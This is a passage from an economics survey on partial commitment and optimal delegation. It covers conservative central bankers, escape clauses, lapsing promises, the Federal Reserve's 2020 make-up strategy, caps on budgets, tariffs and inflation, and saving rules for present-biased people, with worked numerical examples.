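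The test also has weaknesses. Brendon and Ellison describe a path that starts with higher inflation and gradually approaches the constant policy. Policymakers at every date would prefer this path, and the constant policy passes only because the test disregards an advantage that shrinks to nothing in the limit. Without that exception, no policy would pass. With it, many pass, including one in which inflation alternates between high and low. Brendon and Ellison choose among them by requiring the policy to treat all periods alike, but what this means depends on the problem.

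Brendon and Ellison's approach makes it easier to revise a policy when the economy turns out to differ from the original model. If a bank discovers this at date 60 of a committed plan, it can break its commitment and start again, or continue with a plan based on a false model. It can also ask, as Woodford recommends, what it would have promised had it known. Brendon and Ellison find this artificial and perhaps impossible to carry out, since the bank's choices from date 0 to date 59 did not follow that plan. Under their criterion, the bank applies the same test to the options it now has, without consulting the preferences of any earlier date.

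## Partial commitment through conservative officials, escape clauses and lapsing promises

Central banks can rarely bind themselves completely, but breaking a promise usually has consequences for them. Economists have studied three arrangements between full commitment and discretion: appointing a strict official, letting officials break a rule if they accept a penalty, and making promises that may lapse. These can be compared using the loss function from the inflation-bias example, (π − πᵉ − K + u)² + aπ². With K = 1, a = 2 and a shock variance v of 1, discretion gave an expected loss of 2.17, a binding promise of zero inflation gave 2.00, and the best contingent rule gave 1.67.

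### A banker stricter than the public

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, suggested appointing a central banker who puts more weight on inflation than society does. The banker then has full discretion. If the banker's weight is b, average inflation is K/b instead of K/a, and the response to a shock is −u/(1 + b) instead of −u/(1 + a). Society still judges the result by its own weight a, so its expected loss is

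K² + aK²/b² + v(b² + a)/(1 + b)².

A banker with a weight of 5 reduces average inflation from 0.5 to 0.2. The loss is 1 + 0.08 + 0.75 = 1.83, where the second term is the harm from the inflation bias and the third is the harm from shocks. This loss is smaller than the loss under either discretion or the zero-inflation rule.

An infinitely strict banker never lets inflation move, which is equivalent to the zero-inflation rule. Some leniency is always better. A banker with a weight of 100 brings back a bias that harms society by only 0.0002, and reduces the harm from shocks by about 0.02. A banker only slightly stricter than society also helps. Raising the weight b from 2 to 2.1 reduces the harm from the bias by 0.05 and adds only 0.0003 to the harm from shocks, because society's own response to shocks was already the best one and small departures from it do little harm. Rogoff proves that,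 in general, the ideal weight is large but finite, and in this example it is about 5.35.

Under this arrangement, the banker responds too little to large shocks. After a shock of −3, society would want an extra point of inflation to limit the slump, but a banker with a weight of 5 allows only half a point. The government may then want to overrule the banker, and Rogoff's solution works only if the government can't do so freely.

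### Rules that officials can break at a price

Flood and Isard's mixed strategy keeps a simple rule in ordinary times and allows discretion after large shocks. If nobody can specify in advance which shocks justify discretion, the official can decide when to break the rule but incurs a personal penalty for doing so.

Suppose there is no shock in three years out of four, a slump (u = −2) in one year out of eight, and a boom (u = 2) in one year out of eight. The variance of u is still 1. The official gains 3.27 by breaking the zero-inflation rule in a slump, and 0.43 by breaking it in an ordinary year. With a penalty of 1, the official therefore breaks the rule only in slumps. People expect average inflation of 0.13, and society's loss is 1.87, not counting the penalty.

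Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, works out how to set the penalty for devaluing a fixed exchange rate. Letting officials devalue after slightly smaller shocks allows them to protect employment more often, but people then expect more inflation every year, including years when the exchange rate holds. The best threshold balances these two effects, and the right penalty equals the official's gain from devaluing after a shock exactly at the threshold. The penalty has to fall on the official alone, as in Obstfeld's example of a salary cut that goes back into the government's budget.

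His objection is that the official's gain from breaking the rule depends on what people expect. Suppose the penalty in the example above is 0.6. If people expect the official to break the rule only in slumps, the official breaks it only then. But if they expect the official to break it in ordinary years too, they build 0.53 points of inflation into their wages. Zero inflation would then push output about half a point below normal. Breaking the rule in an ordinary year now gains the official 0.78, more than the penalty, so the official breaks it. Society's loss is 2.24, higher than under discretion, because the penalty still stops the official from lowering inflation in booms.

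In this example, a penalty of 1 removes the bad outcome. In Obstfeld's model, shocks vary continuously, and the penalty that produces the best threshold may also allow bad outcomes. Obstfeld measures losses by how much larger the shocks would have to be to make the best contingent rule equally bad. In one of his cases, the official raises inflation by 0.75 points for each point people expect. The intended outcome under this penalty has a loss of 0.87, compared with 1.00 for a permanently fixed exchange rate and 3.36 for discretion, but the penalty also allows outcomes with losses of 2.40 and 3.29.

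That official is not unusually lax. Obstfeld calculates that someone willing to accept three years of unemployment 2 points above normal to lower inflation permanently from 1 per cent to zero would have a figure of 0.735. In a different case, where the temptation is half as large and the official raises inflation by only 0.5 points, the escape clause works as intended. The clause is therefore safest when the temptation is small, which is also when a country has the least need for commitment.

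A country can end up with a bad outcome without ever devaluing, because wages rise in anticipation of a devaluation and unemployment stays high. Obstfeld thought this probably described Italy, where unemployment was 12.0 per cent in 1989 against a European Community average of 9.6 per cent. He acknowledged that Italy's large public debt also damaged its credibility.

Governments can also choose how large a penalty they would face for breaking a promise. They can announce a fixed exchange rate, back their currency with foreign assets by law, or replace it with the dollar. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) models this choice. A stronger commitment convinces more people but carries a larger penalty if broken, and the government must choose before it knows how much it will want to devalue. It tends to commit strongly if the public already trusts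 it and shocks are small, so a strong commitment may no longer be necessary by the time it is safe to make. Cukierman and colleagues use the model to explain why Latin American countries with high inflation had not adopted the dollar. They argue that these governments feared having to go back on the promise.

### Where the penalty comes from

Lohmann's *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (2003) describes her 1992 model, which combines a strict banker with an escape clause. The government can overrule or dismiss the banker, but it suffers a loss if it does. The banker knows this and gives way after a large shock, just enough that dismissal isn't worthwhile. The government therefore never suffers the loss.

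Suppose that in the example the banker's weight is 8 and overruling the banker adds 0.3 to the government's loss. In a slump the banker would choose inflation of 0.35 and the government 1.06. The banker sets 0.74, and the government does not overrule because doing so would not reduce its loss by more than 0.3. In other years the banker sets the inflation he or she prefers. Society's loss is 1.80, compared with 1.85 if nobody could overrule this banker and 1.83 with the best banker of Rogoff's kind.

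In these models the designer picks the cost, but in Lohmann's account it comes from public disapproval. A government that breaks a commitment may lose votes, face higher wage demands or see investors leave. Some of these audiences understand the government's reasons better than others. After German unification, France had good grounds to abandon its fixed exchange rate with the deutsche mark, because German interest rates no longer suited the French economy. Lohmann argues that French voters would not have understood the explanation and would have punished the government anyway. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, regularly missed its targets for money growth, but kept its reputation by explaining the misses to banks, unions and economists who understood them.

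An audience like the Bundesbank's would help with Obstfeld's problem, since it would excuse a breach in a slump and punish one in an ordinary year. But Lohmann notes that expert audiences are often too small to impose much of a penalty. Voters can impose a large one, but they can distinguish only a few situations, so she suggests combining several audiences. She offers historical illustrations, not a test, and a government that relies on public disapproval can't fine-tune that disapproval as the models require.

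### Promises that may lapse

A central bank can also promise to follow the best contingent rule even if everyone knows it may break the promise. Suppose it keeps the promise each year with probability p and otherwise uses discretion, and people set their expectations without knowing which it will do. In the example the expected loss is then 3/(2 + p) + 2/3. If the bank keeps its promise half the time, the expected loss is 1.87, and the promise achieves 60 per cent of the gain from full commitment.

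| Arrangement | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Escape clause, bad outcome | 2.24 |
| Discretion | 2.17 |
| Zero-inflation rule | 2.00 |
| Escape clause, good outcome | 1.87 |
| Contingent rule kept half the time | 1.87 |
| Banker with a weight of 5 | 1.83 |
| Banker with a weight of 8, overruled at a cost of 0.3 | 1.80 |
| Best contingent rule | 1.67 |

The order depends on the numbers. If slumps were rarer and deeper, for example, escape clauses would do better relative to a strict banker.

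The gains come more slowly when the promise covers a path over many quarters, as in the New Keynesian model, where the bank promises to keep inflation low after a cost shock has passed. In *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003) assume that each quarter there is a fixed, publicly known probability that a new central banker takes office. Each new banker drops the predecessor's promises, makes a new plan and keeps to it. The survival chances in the table below are calculated from the average tenures reported in the paper.

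| Weight on output | Average life of a promise | Chance it survives each quarter | Share of the gain from full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 quarters | 50% | 39% |
| 0.05 | 6 quarters | 83% | 78% |
| 0.05 | 14 quarters | 93% | 90% |
| 1 | 4 quarters | 75% | 29% |
| 1 | 8 quarters | 88% | 52% |
| 1 | 19 quarters | 95% | 76% |
| 1 | 50 quarters | 98% | 90% |

Schaumburg and Tambalotti conclude that a central bank gets most of the gains from commitment even at fairly low levels of credibility. Debortoli, Maih and Nunes (2014), in *Loose Commitment in Medium-Scale Macroeconomic Models*, reach the opposite conclusion with a larger model of the US economy. They find that a central bank with little credibility gains little from a partial improvement, while one with high credibility loses a lot from a small lapse.

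Part of this disagreement arises because the papers measure credibility differently. Schaumburg and Tambalotti use how long a promise lasts on average, whereas Debortoli and colleagues use the chance that it survives the next quarter. Raising that chance from 50 to 75 per cent lengthens the average life from two quarters to four, but raising it from 95 to 98 per cent lengthens it from 20 to 50. When credibility is measured by the chance of survival, Schaumburg and Tambalotti's gains also come mostly when that chance is already high, especially if the weight on output is 1.

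Promises are also harder to benefit from in the larger model, because wages and prices both adjust slowly. After a shock that raises wages, the bank's temptation to abandon its plan peaks about nine quarters later. A promise with a 50 per cent chance of surviving each quarter has about a 0.2 per cent chance of lasting that long, compared with 39 per cent for a promise with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each quarter. Debortoli and colleagues find that 90 per cent best matches US data on interest rates and inflation, but they compared a few statistics rather than doing a full estimation.

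They estimate that losing all credibility would do as much harm as a permanent 0.47-point change in inflation. In *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues also find that lack of commitment causes a large loss compared with inflation targeting. In their model, the central bank's temptation raises average inflation.

A central bank can't make people believe its promises just by deciding to keep them. In Schaumburg and Tambalotti's model, if people expect a promise to lapse and the bank keeps it anyway, the recession is deeper than it would be for a trusted bank. They compare this to the early 1980s, when Paul Volcker's Federal Reserve accepted a severe recession, ostensibly to establish its credibility. The public in their model can't learn from such behaviour, so the model can't show whether the recession was worth it.

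### The Federal Reserve's promise to make up for low inflation

In August 2020 the Federal Reserve announced that after inflation had run persistently below its 2 per cent target, it would likely aim for inflation moderately above 2 per cent for some time. Its interest rate was already near zero, but if people expected higher inflation later, borrowing would immediately become cheaper in real terms. The promise was time-inconsistent because once the economy recovered, the Fed would no longer need the extra inflation.

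In September the Fed added that it expected to keep its rate near zero until employment had reached its maximum sustainable level and inflation had reached 2 per cent and was on course to exceed it moderately for some time. It also said that it would adjust policy if risks to its goals emerged. This was an escape clause, but it specified no particular circumstances.

Inflation passed 2 per cent in March 2021, but the Fed did not raise its rate until March 2022, when inflation was above 6 per cent. Its promises probably caused some of this delay. In December 2021 it acknowledged that inflation had exceeded 2 per cent for some time, but still expected to wait for maximum employment. By then the employment condition, rather than the promise to make up for low inflation, was keeping the rate down. The Fed's forecasts also gave it a reason to wait. In June 2021 its officials expected inflation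 to fall back to about 2 per cent in 2022, and a bank with that forecast might have waited without any promise. The Bank of England, which had not promised to make up for past low inflation, raised its rate only three months before the Fed.

The Fed dropped the make-up promise in August 2025, at a review it had planned when it adopted the framework. Jerome Powell, its chair at the time, said that the idea of a deliberate, moderate overshoot had proved irrelevant, because the inflation that arrived was neither deliberate nor moderate. The promise had lasted twenty quarters. In Schaumburg and Tambalotti's model with a low weight on output, promises that last fourteen quarters on average are enough for 90 per cent of the gain from commitment. But promises in the model lapse at random, whereas the Fed abandoned this one after a surge in inflation had made it unattractive, and before it had to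 produce extra inflation on purpose.

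## Limiting the choices of a better-informed agent

Obstfeld's escape clause works only if someone can penalise the official for breaking the rule. Often nobody can, and only the official knows whether circumstances justified the breach. The remaining option is to decide in advance which actions the official may take. Economists call this the delegation problem. A principal chooses a set of permitted actions, and an agent then picks one of them after seeing a shock that the principal cannot see. The principal wants the agent to respond to the shock, but the agent's preferences differ from the principal's. Bengt Holmström first analysed the problem in 1977. The principal and agent may be a legislature and its central bank, or a saver and her own later self.

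Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, explain why the principal often can't pay the agent for good choices. The law may forbid a regulator from paying the firm it regulates, and in other settings payments may violate social or ethical norms. Where payment is possible, delegation may be unnecessary. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2003), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, cite Carl Walsh's result that a contract can lead a central banker who cares about pay to follow the best contingent rule, but add that governments rarely if ever use such contracts.

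The principal could also ask the agent to report the shock and promise an action for each report. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, note that this is equivalent to letting the agent choose from a set of actions, because the agent will make the report that leads to the action they like best. The council that reported a dry month every year did this.

### Where to put the cap

Suppose a company's head office sets the budget for a division. The division's need, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 million, and only the division's manager knows it. Head office wants the budget to equal θ, while the manager wants θ + b. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual budget and the budget it wants.

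If the manager chooses freely, the budget is always too high by b, so head office loses b². If head office fixes the budget at 0.5, its expected loss is 1/12. Holmström proved that in this case head office does best by letting the manager choose any budget up to 1 − b.

With b = 0.25, the cap is 0.75. A manager whose need is below 0.5 takes 0.25 more than necessary, and everyone else takes 0.75. Needs below 0.5 contribute 0.031 to the expected loss. Needs above 0.5 contribute only 0.010, because the budget is then at most 0.25 from the need and often much closer. The total is 0.042, compared with 0.063 for free choice and 0.083 for a fixed budget.

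The best cap equals the average need of the managers it constrains. A small change in the cap affects only those managers, who all receive the same budget, and with squared losses the best single budget for a group is its average need. A cap of c constrains managers with needs from c − b to 1, whose average need is (1 + c − b)/2. This equals c when c = 1 − b. In the example, a cap of 0.9 would be too high because the managers it constrains need only 0.825 on average. A cap of 0.6 would be too low because the managers it constrains need 0.675 on average. A lower limit on the budget would only do harm, since it would raise budgets that are already too high.

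| Bias b | Best cap | Share of needs for which the manager chooses freely | Loss with cap | Loss with free choice | Loss with fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 80% | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 50% | 0.042 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 20% | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The loss with the cap is b² − 4b³/3, which is lower than the loss from either a fixed budget or complete freedom for any b between 0 and 0.5. When b is 0.5, even a manager who needs nothing wants the full 0.5 that the cap allows, so the cap works as a fixed budget. For any larger bias, head office does best to keep the budget at 0.5. The manager therefore loses discretion gradually as the bias grows.

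Head office also has to bind itself. If a manager picks 0.6, head office can work out that the division needs only 0.35, and would like to cut the budget. Managers who expected this would not reveal their need through their choice. Suppose head office kept the final decision and only asked managers whether their need was above or below some dividing line. It would then give each group a budget equal to its average need. With b = 0.25, a manager exactly on the line would claim the higher need wherever the line was, so head office could believe neither answer, and the loss would return to 0.083.

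Repeated dealings can replace a formal commitment by the principal. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, study a long-lived principal who deals with a succession of short-lived agents. They find that when the bias is small, the best arrangement is to delegate decisions up to a threshold.

### Permitted sets with gaps

Some principals offer a few separate options instead of a range. Hospitals, for instance, may ask volunteers to choose from a list of fixed shifts. Whether leaving gaps between the options helps depends on how likely the different shocks are and how the agent's bias varies with them.

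Suppose head office, still facing a bias of 0.25, also forbids budgets between 0.4 and 0.6. This affects managers with needs between 0.15 and 0.35. Those with needs below 0.25 move down to 0.4, which reduces their average loss to head office from 0.063 to 0.041. The others move up to 0.6, which raises their average loss to 0.091. If the two groups are equally large, the overall average is 0.066, so the gap is slightly harmful. It would help if the lower group made up more than about 57 per cent of the affected managers.

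A single interval is therefore best as long as high shocks are not too much rarer than low ones. Ball and Gao use a general version of this condition, in which the probability density of the shocks must not fall at a proportional rate faster than 1/b. With b = 0.25, the density can fall by up to about a third for every increase of 0.1 in the need, and a smaller bias allows a steeper fall.

A different problem arises when the agent responds too weakly to news. Suppose a committee sees a shock γ, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and wants to change interest rates by γ points. The principal wants a change of 3γ − 1, which ranges from a cut of one point to a rise of two. If the committee chooses freely, the expected loss is 0.33, and if the rise is fixed at half a point, it is 0.75. If the committee must either cut by 0.25 points or raise by 1.25, the expected loss falls to 0.19.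 The committee would never choose either of these actions if it were free, but the restriction forces it to react more strongly to the shock.

Melumad and Shibano proved in 1991 that two extreme options like these are best if the principal's ideal action changes more than twice as fast as the agent's and the two ideals coincide for some intermediate shock. Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo (2025), in *Generalized Delegation*, derive this result as a special case of a broader condition that also covers sets combining ranges with gaps. In one of their examples, the agent again wants γ, but the principal wants 0 for most low shocks and 1 for most high ones. If the principal wants an action between 0 and 1 only for shocks within 0.125 of the midpoint, the best set allows actions from 0 to 0.07 and from 0.93 to 1.

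Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, show that a single interval of actions is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. But Ball and Gao find that if the agent has to make an effort to learn the shock and the bias is small, the best set has a gap around the action the agent would choose without learning anything, as well as a cap.

Suppose the manager's bias is 0.1. A manager who does not know the division's need would choose a budget of 0.6, while head office would choose 0.5. If head office forbids everything between 0.5 and 0.7, the uninformed manager can do no better than 0.5. This leaves the manager worse off by 0.01 and head office better off by the same amount. An informed manager wants one of the forbidden budgets only occasionally, so the gap leaves each side worse off by less than 0.001 on average. The manager therefore has more reason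 to find out what the division needs.

With an unbiased manager, both sides would choose 0.5 without information, so a gap in the permitted choices that makes ignorance unpleasant for the manager also hurts head office. For this reason, Ball and Gao find that a principal may do better with a slightly biased agent than an unbiased one, though they prove this only for a certain range of effort costs. Their result matters for the wider trade-off between commitment and flexibility because the agent's information depends on the rule. Tight limits waste information the agent already has and may also stop the agent from acquiring any.

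The principal may not know the size of the bias either, for example when the agent is a successor more capable than its predecessor. The principal could then offer several sets of permitted actions, so that agents with different biases choose different sets. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* shows that a single cap for everyone is best if the principal dislikes large errors strongly enough. Gan, Hu and Weng (2021), in *Optimal Contingent Delegation*, study two agents whose actions need to fit together, and find conditions under which each should still get an interval, but one that depends on the other agent's information.

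### Caps on tariffs

Trade agreements are a real example of a cap. Members of the World Trade Organization mostly agree on maximum tariffs, not exact ones. In Amador and Bagwell's model, only the importing government knows how much pressure it faces from its domestic industry. The governments design the agreement for their joint benefit, knowing that the importing government will later choose the tariff it prefers among those the agreement allows. Under certain conditions the best agreement is a cap, where a government under strong pressure charges the maximum and others charge less.

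Many governments set tariffs below the agreed limits. Amador and Bagwell cite an estimate that world trade would fall by 9.9 per cent if the major economies raised their tariffs to those limits. The model predicts this gap, but the gap is weak evidence for the model, because other economists have explained it by the cost of writing detailed agreements.

Amador and Bagwell also consider letting governments set exceptional tariffs if they first go through wasteful procedures. This resembles an escape clause, except that the waste hurts both sides. When both sides' losses are equally curved, as in the head office example, their conditions for a cap to be best are the same with and without this option, so it adds nothing. Compensation that passes efficiently from one government to the other would improve on the cap.

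### An inflation cap

Athey and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a central bank that shares society's goals. Its bias comes entirely from time inconsistency. Each year society's loss is

(π − πᵉ − K)² + (π − θ)²,

where π, πᵉ and K (the temptation) are as in the inflation-bias example, and θ is the inflation rate that would do least direct harm in current conditions. It averages zero, and only the central bank can see it.

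Under discretion the bank sets π = K + θ/2. The best contingent rule is π = θ/2, but nobody can enforce it because only the bank knows θ. Athey and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the distribution of θ, the best enforceable rule is a cap on inflation, which may be so low that it leaves the bank no choice.

Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and K = 0.375. The best cap is then 0.25, and it binds whenever θ is positive.

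| Regime | Average inflation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-inflation rule | 0 | 0.474 |
| Discretion | 0.375 | 0.448 |
| Cap of 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Best contingent rule (requires θ to be public) | 0 | 0.307 |

The cap also reduces inflation in years when it does not bind. If θ is −0.5, the bank sets inflation of 0.125 under discretion and zero under the cap. People know that the bank cannot choose very high inflation in other years, so they expect lower inflation on average, which leads the bank to choose less. In the head office example, a cap has no effect on managers whose needs are low.

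The stronger the temptation, the lower the best cap. With K = 0.1 the best cap binds for 17 per cent of shocks, with K = 0.375 for half of them, and with K = 1 or more for all of them. At K = 1, even a bank that sees the lowest possible θ would not want inflation below zero when people expect zero, so a cap of zero has the same effect as a zero-inflation rule. How much discretion to allow therefore depends on the size of the temptation relative to the variation in the bank's private information. If King is right that K is zero, complete discretion is best in the model.

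Athey and colleagues find that it doesn't help to make the rule depend on the bank's record, for instance by allowing high inflation this year only in exchange for less next year. Any punishment that makes the future worse for the bank also makes it worse for society, whereas in an ordinary contract a fine on the agent is income for the principal. Their proof requires shocks to follow a sufficiently regular distribution, such as the uniform one above, and they give two examples of other distributions where the bank's record should count. It may also be worth using the record if the public later gets fairly precise evidence of what the bank knew. If the public can observe some conditions in advance, the cap can vary with them, which Athey and colleagues interpret as a form of inflation targeting.

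### Limits that depend on past promises

McCallum objected that this model leaves out forward-looking behaviour, because its inflation depends only on what people expected for the current year. Waki, Dennis and Fujiwara (2018), in *The optimal degree of monetary discretion in a new Keynesian model*, put a central bank with private information into the New Keynesian model, where promises about future inflation help the bank today, but society has to make sure the bank keeps them.

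In their best arrangement, society sets a permitted range for inflation each quarter, based on the average inflation that the bank promised the quarter before. Suppose that θ is again equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and that an unrestricted bank would set inflation at θ/2, ignoring its promise for the following quarter. If the bank promised average inflation of zero, it needs no limits, because it will deliver that anyway. A cap of zero makes it keep a promise of −0.125, and a floor of zero makes it keep a promise of 0.125. If it promised −0.5, it must set inflation at −0.5 whatever θ is.

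By this reasoning, the Federal Reserve's 2020 promise of inflation moderately above 2 per cent would have needed a floor on inflation to enforce it. In Athey and colleagues' model, a floor is never useful because the central bank is always tempted towards more inflation.

Waki and colleagues also find that a permitted range that stays the same every quarter is worse than no limits if it ever binds. In their model, the purpose of restricting the bank is to make next quarter's inflation depend on this quarter's shock, which a fixed range can't do. The two papers reach different conclusions about fixed caps because they model different sources of time inconsistency. A fixed cap suits a central bank that is always tempted in the same direction, but a bank that is tempted only to abandon particular promises needs limits that change with those promises.

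When the limits do not bind, the bank in their model ignores its earlier promise and responds only to the current shock, whereas under the timeless rule last quarter's output gap always affects policy. If the bank starts with a promise far from what it would choose freely, it may temporarily lose all discretion, but it always regains some. Its promises also respond less to shocks than they would if θ were public, because a more extreme promise means tighter limits in the next quarter, so the bank can make less use of what it knows by then.

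## Saving rules for a person tempted to overspend

The principal and the agent in a delegation problem can be the same person at two dates. Amador and colleagues model someone who has to divide a sum y between spending now, c, and saving for later, k. Ahead of time, the earlier self values the outcome at

θU(c) + W(k),

where U and W measure the benefits of spending now and later. θ is a taste shock, which says how badly the person turns out to need money now, and it averages 1. When the time comes, the later self learns θ and maximises

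θU(c) + βW(k),

where β is at most 1. The two selves agree about the need but not about the future, and 1 − β measures the strength of the temptation. With β = 0.8, a later self with a need of 1 is as eager to spend as the earlier self would be with a need of 1.25.

Nobody else can see θ, so the earlier self can only decide which combinations of spending and saving to leave available. The model has no transfers, so a person can't arrange to have more money in total when the need is high. Amador and colleagues leave out such insurance partly to isolate the effect of removing choices, and partly because many people can put money in a locked account but can't insure against changes in their own needs.

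### Two possible needs

Suppose the person has 100 to divide, U and W are logarithms, and the need θ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The earlier self wants to save 100/(1 + θ), which is 66.7 when the need is low and 40 when it is high. With β = 0.5, a later self who chooses freely saves only 50 and 25 in those two cases.

If the earlier self permits only the two ideal savings amounts, a later self with a low need to spend will choose to save 40. To prevent this, the rule has to make the higher amount more attractive to that later self and the lower amount less attractive. The best amounts to permit are 62.5 and 37.5.

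| Need | Ideal saving | Free choice (β = 0.5) | Best rule (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7 | 50 | 62.5 |
| 1.5 | 40 | 25 | 37.5 |

The rule allows some extra spending in both cases so that the person can respond to the need. If β is at least 0.575, this allowance is unnecessary, because a later self with a low need already prefers saving 66.7 to saving 40. If β is one-third or less, the best rule is to save 50 whatever happens.

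Amador and colleagues prove that freedom always stops being worthwhile at β = θₗ/θₕ, the ratio of the low need to the high one. The rule should separate the two cases when β is above this ratio and treat them alike when it is below. At the ratio, a later self with a low need is as eager to spend as the earlier self would be with a high need, so the later self's preferences don't distinguish a real need from temptation.

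### A minimum level of saving

When needs vary continuously, no saving rule can achieve the ideal plan, even if the temptation to overspend is weak. Amador and colleagues show that the best rule then always sets the same spending for all of the highest levels of need.

The reason is easiest to see by asking whether to add one more option with a little more spending and a little less saving. Let θ̂ be the need at which the later self is just indifferent to the new option, so that everyone with a higher need takes it. For the later self at θ̂, one more unit of U is worth θ̂/β units of W, so the option must cost that much in W. The earlier self values the extra unit of U at the average need of those who take the option. Adding it is therefore worthwhile only if

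average need above θ̂ > θ̂/β.

Near the top of the range, the few people above θ̂ have an average need barely higher than θ̂, while θ̂/β is clearly higher than θ̂, so this condition can't hold. The rule should therefore stop offering new options at the need θₚ where the average need of the people above it equals θₚ/β. Everyone above θₚ gets the same combination of spending and saving, which amounts to a minimum level of saving.

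Suppose needs are equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, with U and W still logarithms. The average of the needs above θₚ is (θₚ + 1.5)/2, and setting this equal to θₚ/β gives θₚ = 1.5β/(2 − β). With β = 0.8, θₚ is 1. People with needs below 1 choose freely, and everyone else saves the minimum of 44.4. The earlier self would choose this amount for a need of 1.25, the average among those the minimum constrains. The cap on the division's budget followed the same principle. The minimum is more than the ideal 40 for someone with a need of 1.5 and less than the ideal 50 for someone with a need of 1.

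Each loss in the table below is the percentage of the whole sum that the earlier self would give up to have the ideal plan instead.

| β | Minimum saving | How often it binds | Loss with minimum | Loss with free choice | Loss with fixed saving of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 42.3 | 27% | 0.11 | 0.14 | 1.09 |
| 0.8 | 44.4 | 50% | 0.36 | 0.61 | 1.09 |
| 0.6 | 48.3 | 86% | 0.96 | 3.11 | 1.09 |
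| 0.5 | 50 | 100% | 1.09 | 5.60 | 1.09 |

Amador and colleagues prove in general that a stronger temptation calls for a higher minimum that binds more often. At β = 0.5 or below, the rule leaves the person no freedom. With the same β but only two possible needs, 0.5 and 1.5, the best rule still let the person respond, because the needs were far enough apart for the rule to offer two very different amounts and nothing between them.

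A person can follow such a rule without a legislator or a contract if a locked account pays the same interest as an ordinary one and releases its money only at the later date. Someone with β = 0.8 would put 44.4 in the locked account and the rest in the ordinary one, and then choose freely how much of the rest to spend. In an earlier version of the paper, Amador and colleagues extended the result to any finite number of periods, provided each period's need is independent of the last.

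The model also covers cases in which one person restricts another. A parent or government may value schooling more than a child does, while only the child knows how much leisure is worth on a given day. A minimum amount of schooling then corresponds to the minimum saving. Amador and colleagues apply the same mathematics to a government that values public spending more than its citizens do.

### When a minimum is not enough

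Although some minimum is always part of the best rule, it may not be the whole of it. The answer depends on how the needs are distributed. Let F(θ) be the probability that the need is at most θ, and f(θ) its density. A minimum with complete freedom above it is the best rule if and only if

G(θ) = F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ)

never falls as θ rises towards θₚ. To prove this, Amador and colleagues attach a price to the budget limit at each level of need and add the prices up. The running total can't fall, and wherever the person chooses freely it has to equal G.

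As with the cap on the division's budget, higher needs must not become rare too quickly. For a smooth density, a need that is 1 per cent higher can be at most (2 − β)/(1 − β) per cent less likely. This limit is 6 per cent for β = 0.8 and 3 per cent for β = 0.5. The uniform distribution in the example easily meets the condition, and almost any distribution meets it if the temptation is weak enough.

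The condition is harder to check for real savers. A free choice between spending and saving reveals only the ratio θ/β, so a person with great needs looks the same as one who is strongly tempted to spend. Amador and colleagues note that observed choices identify the distribution of needs once the utility functions and β are known. If the distribution describes only what the person believes about future needs, someone has to ask the person beforehand.

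If G decreases anywhere below θₚ, the earlier self can improve on the minimum by forbidding a middle range of amounts. As with the gap in the division's permitted budgets, this helps when the lower needs it affects are common enough. The rule that allowed only 62.5 and 37.5 is an extreme case.

The earlier self may even want to waste money, which economists call money burning. Suppose β = 0.6 and the need is usually 0.5 or 1.5 but very occasionally 0.75. The earlier self can permit saving the ideal amounts for the two common needs, 66.7 and 40. With a need of 0.75, the later self would then save 40, although the ideal is 57.1. If the earlier self also permitted saving 57.1, a later self with a need of 0.5 would choose it too. But the earlier self can add an option to spend 57.05, save 42.6 and throw away the remaining 0.35. The waste is just enough to deter a later self with a need of 0.5,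 and a later self with a need of 0.75 saves 2.6 more than without the option. Amador and colleagues found that money burning can be best when the middle need is rare, and that their condition on G rules it out when needs vary continuously.

Amador and colleagues concluded that money burning is never necessary with two possible needs. In *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties*, Ambrus and Egorov (2012) argue that it is more common than this. They say the earlier analysis implicitly assumes that the person withdraws something in every period, whatever the need.

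Suppose each unit of money adds the same benefit, so that U(c) = c and W(k) = k. The need is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, and β = 0.4. The earlier self wants to save all 100 when the need is low and spend all of it when the need is high. A later self with a low need values spending the 100 at 50 and saving it at 40, so it spends. The best rule lets the person either leave the money alone or withdraw all of it with a 20 per cent penalty. A later self with a low need values the 80 left after the penalty at 40, the same as saving, so it has no reason to withdraw. The earlier self's average payoff is 110, compared with 100 under free choice and 125 under the ideal plan.

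The person loses 20 to the penalty in every real emergency, but nothing else can distinguish emergencies from temptation in this example. The earlier examples exclude such cases because they use logarithms, which make spending or saving nothing infinitely bad. Ambrus and Egorov show that, for any utility function that fits the original framework, money burning is best for some parameter values. They also find that the best plan can include withdrawal penalties for high needs when needs vary continuously.

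The result that the highest needs get the same treatment also relies on needs having an upper limit. Under a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit, the average need above any level θ̂ can be 1.5θ̂. With β = 0.8, this always exceeds θ̂/β = 1.25θ̂, so adding another option is always worthwhile and complete freedom is best. If large needs are rare enough that the average is at most 1.25θ̂, the best rule leaves no freedom. A saver deciding whether to allow for catastrophic expenses therefore needs to know a lot about the rarest ones.

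### When resisting is possible but costly

The later self in this model always gives in to temptation, but Amador and colleagues also study a person who can partly resist it, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's restaurant example. Resisting lowers this person's utility by φ times the amount by which the later self's payoff falls short of the best one available.

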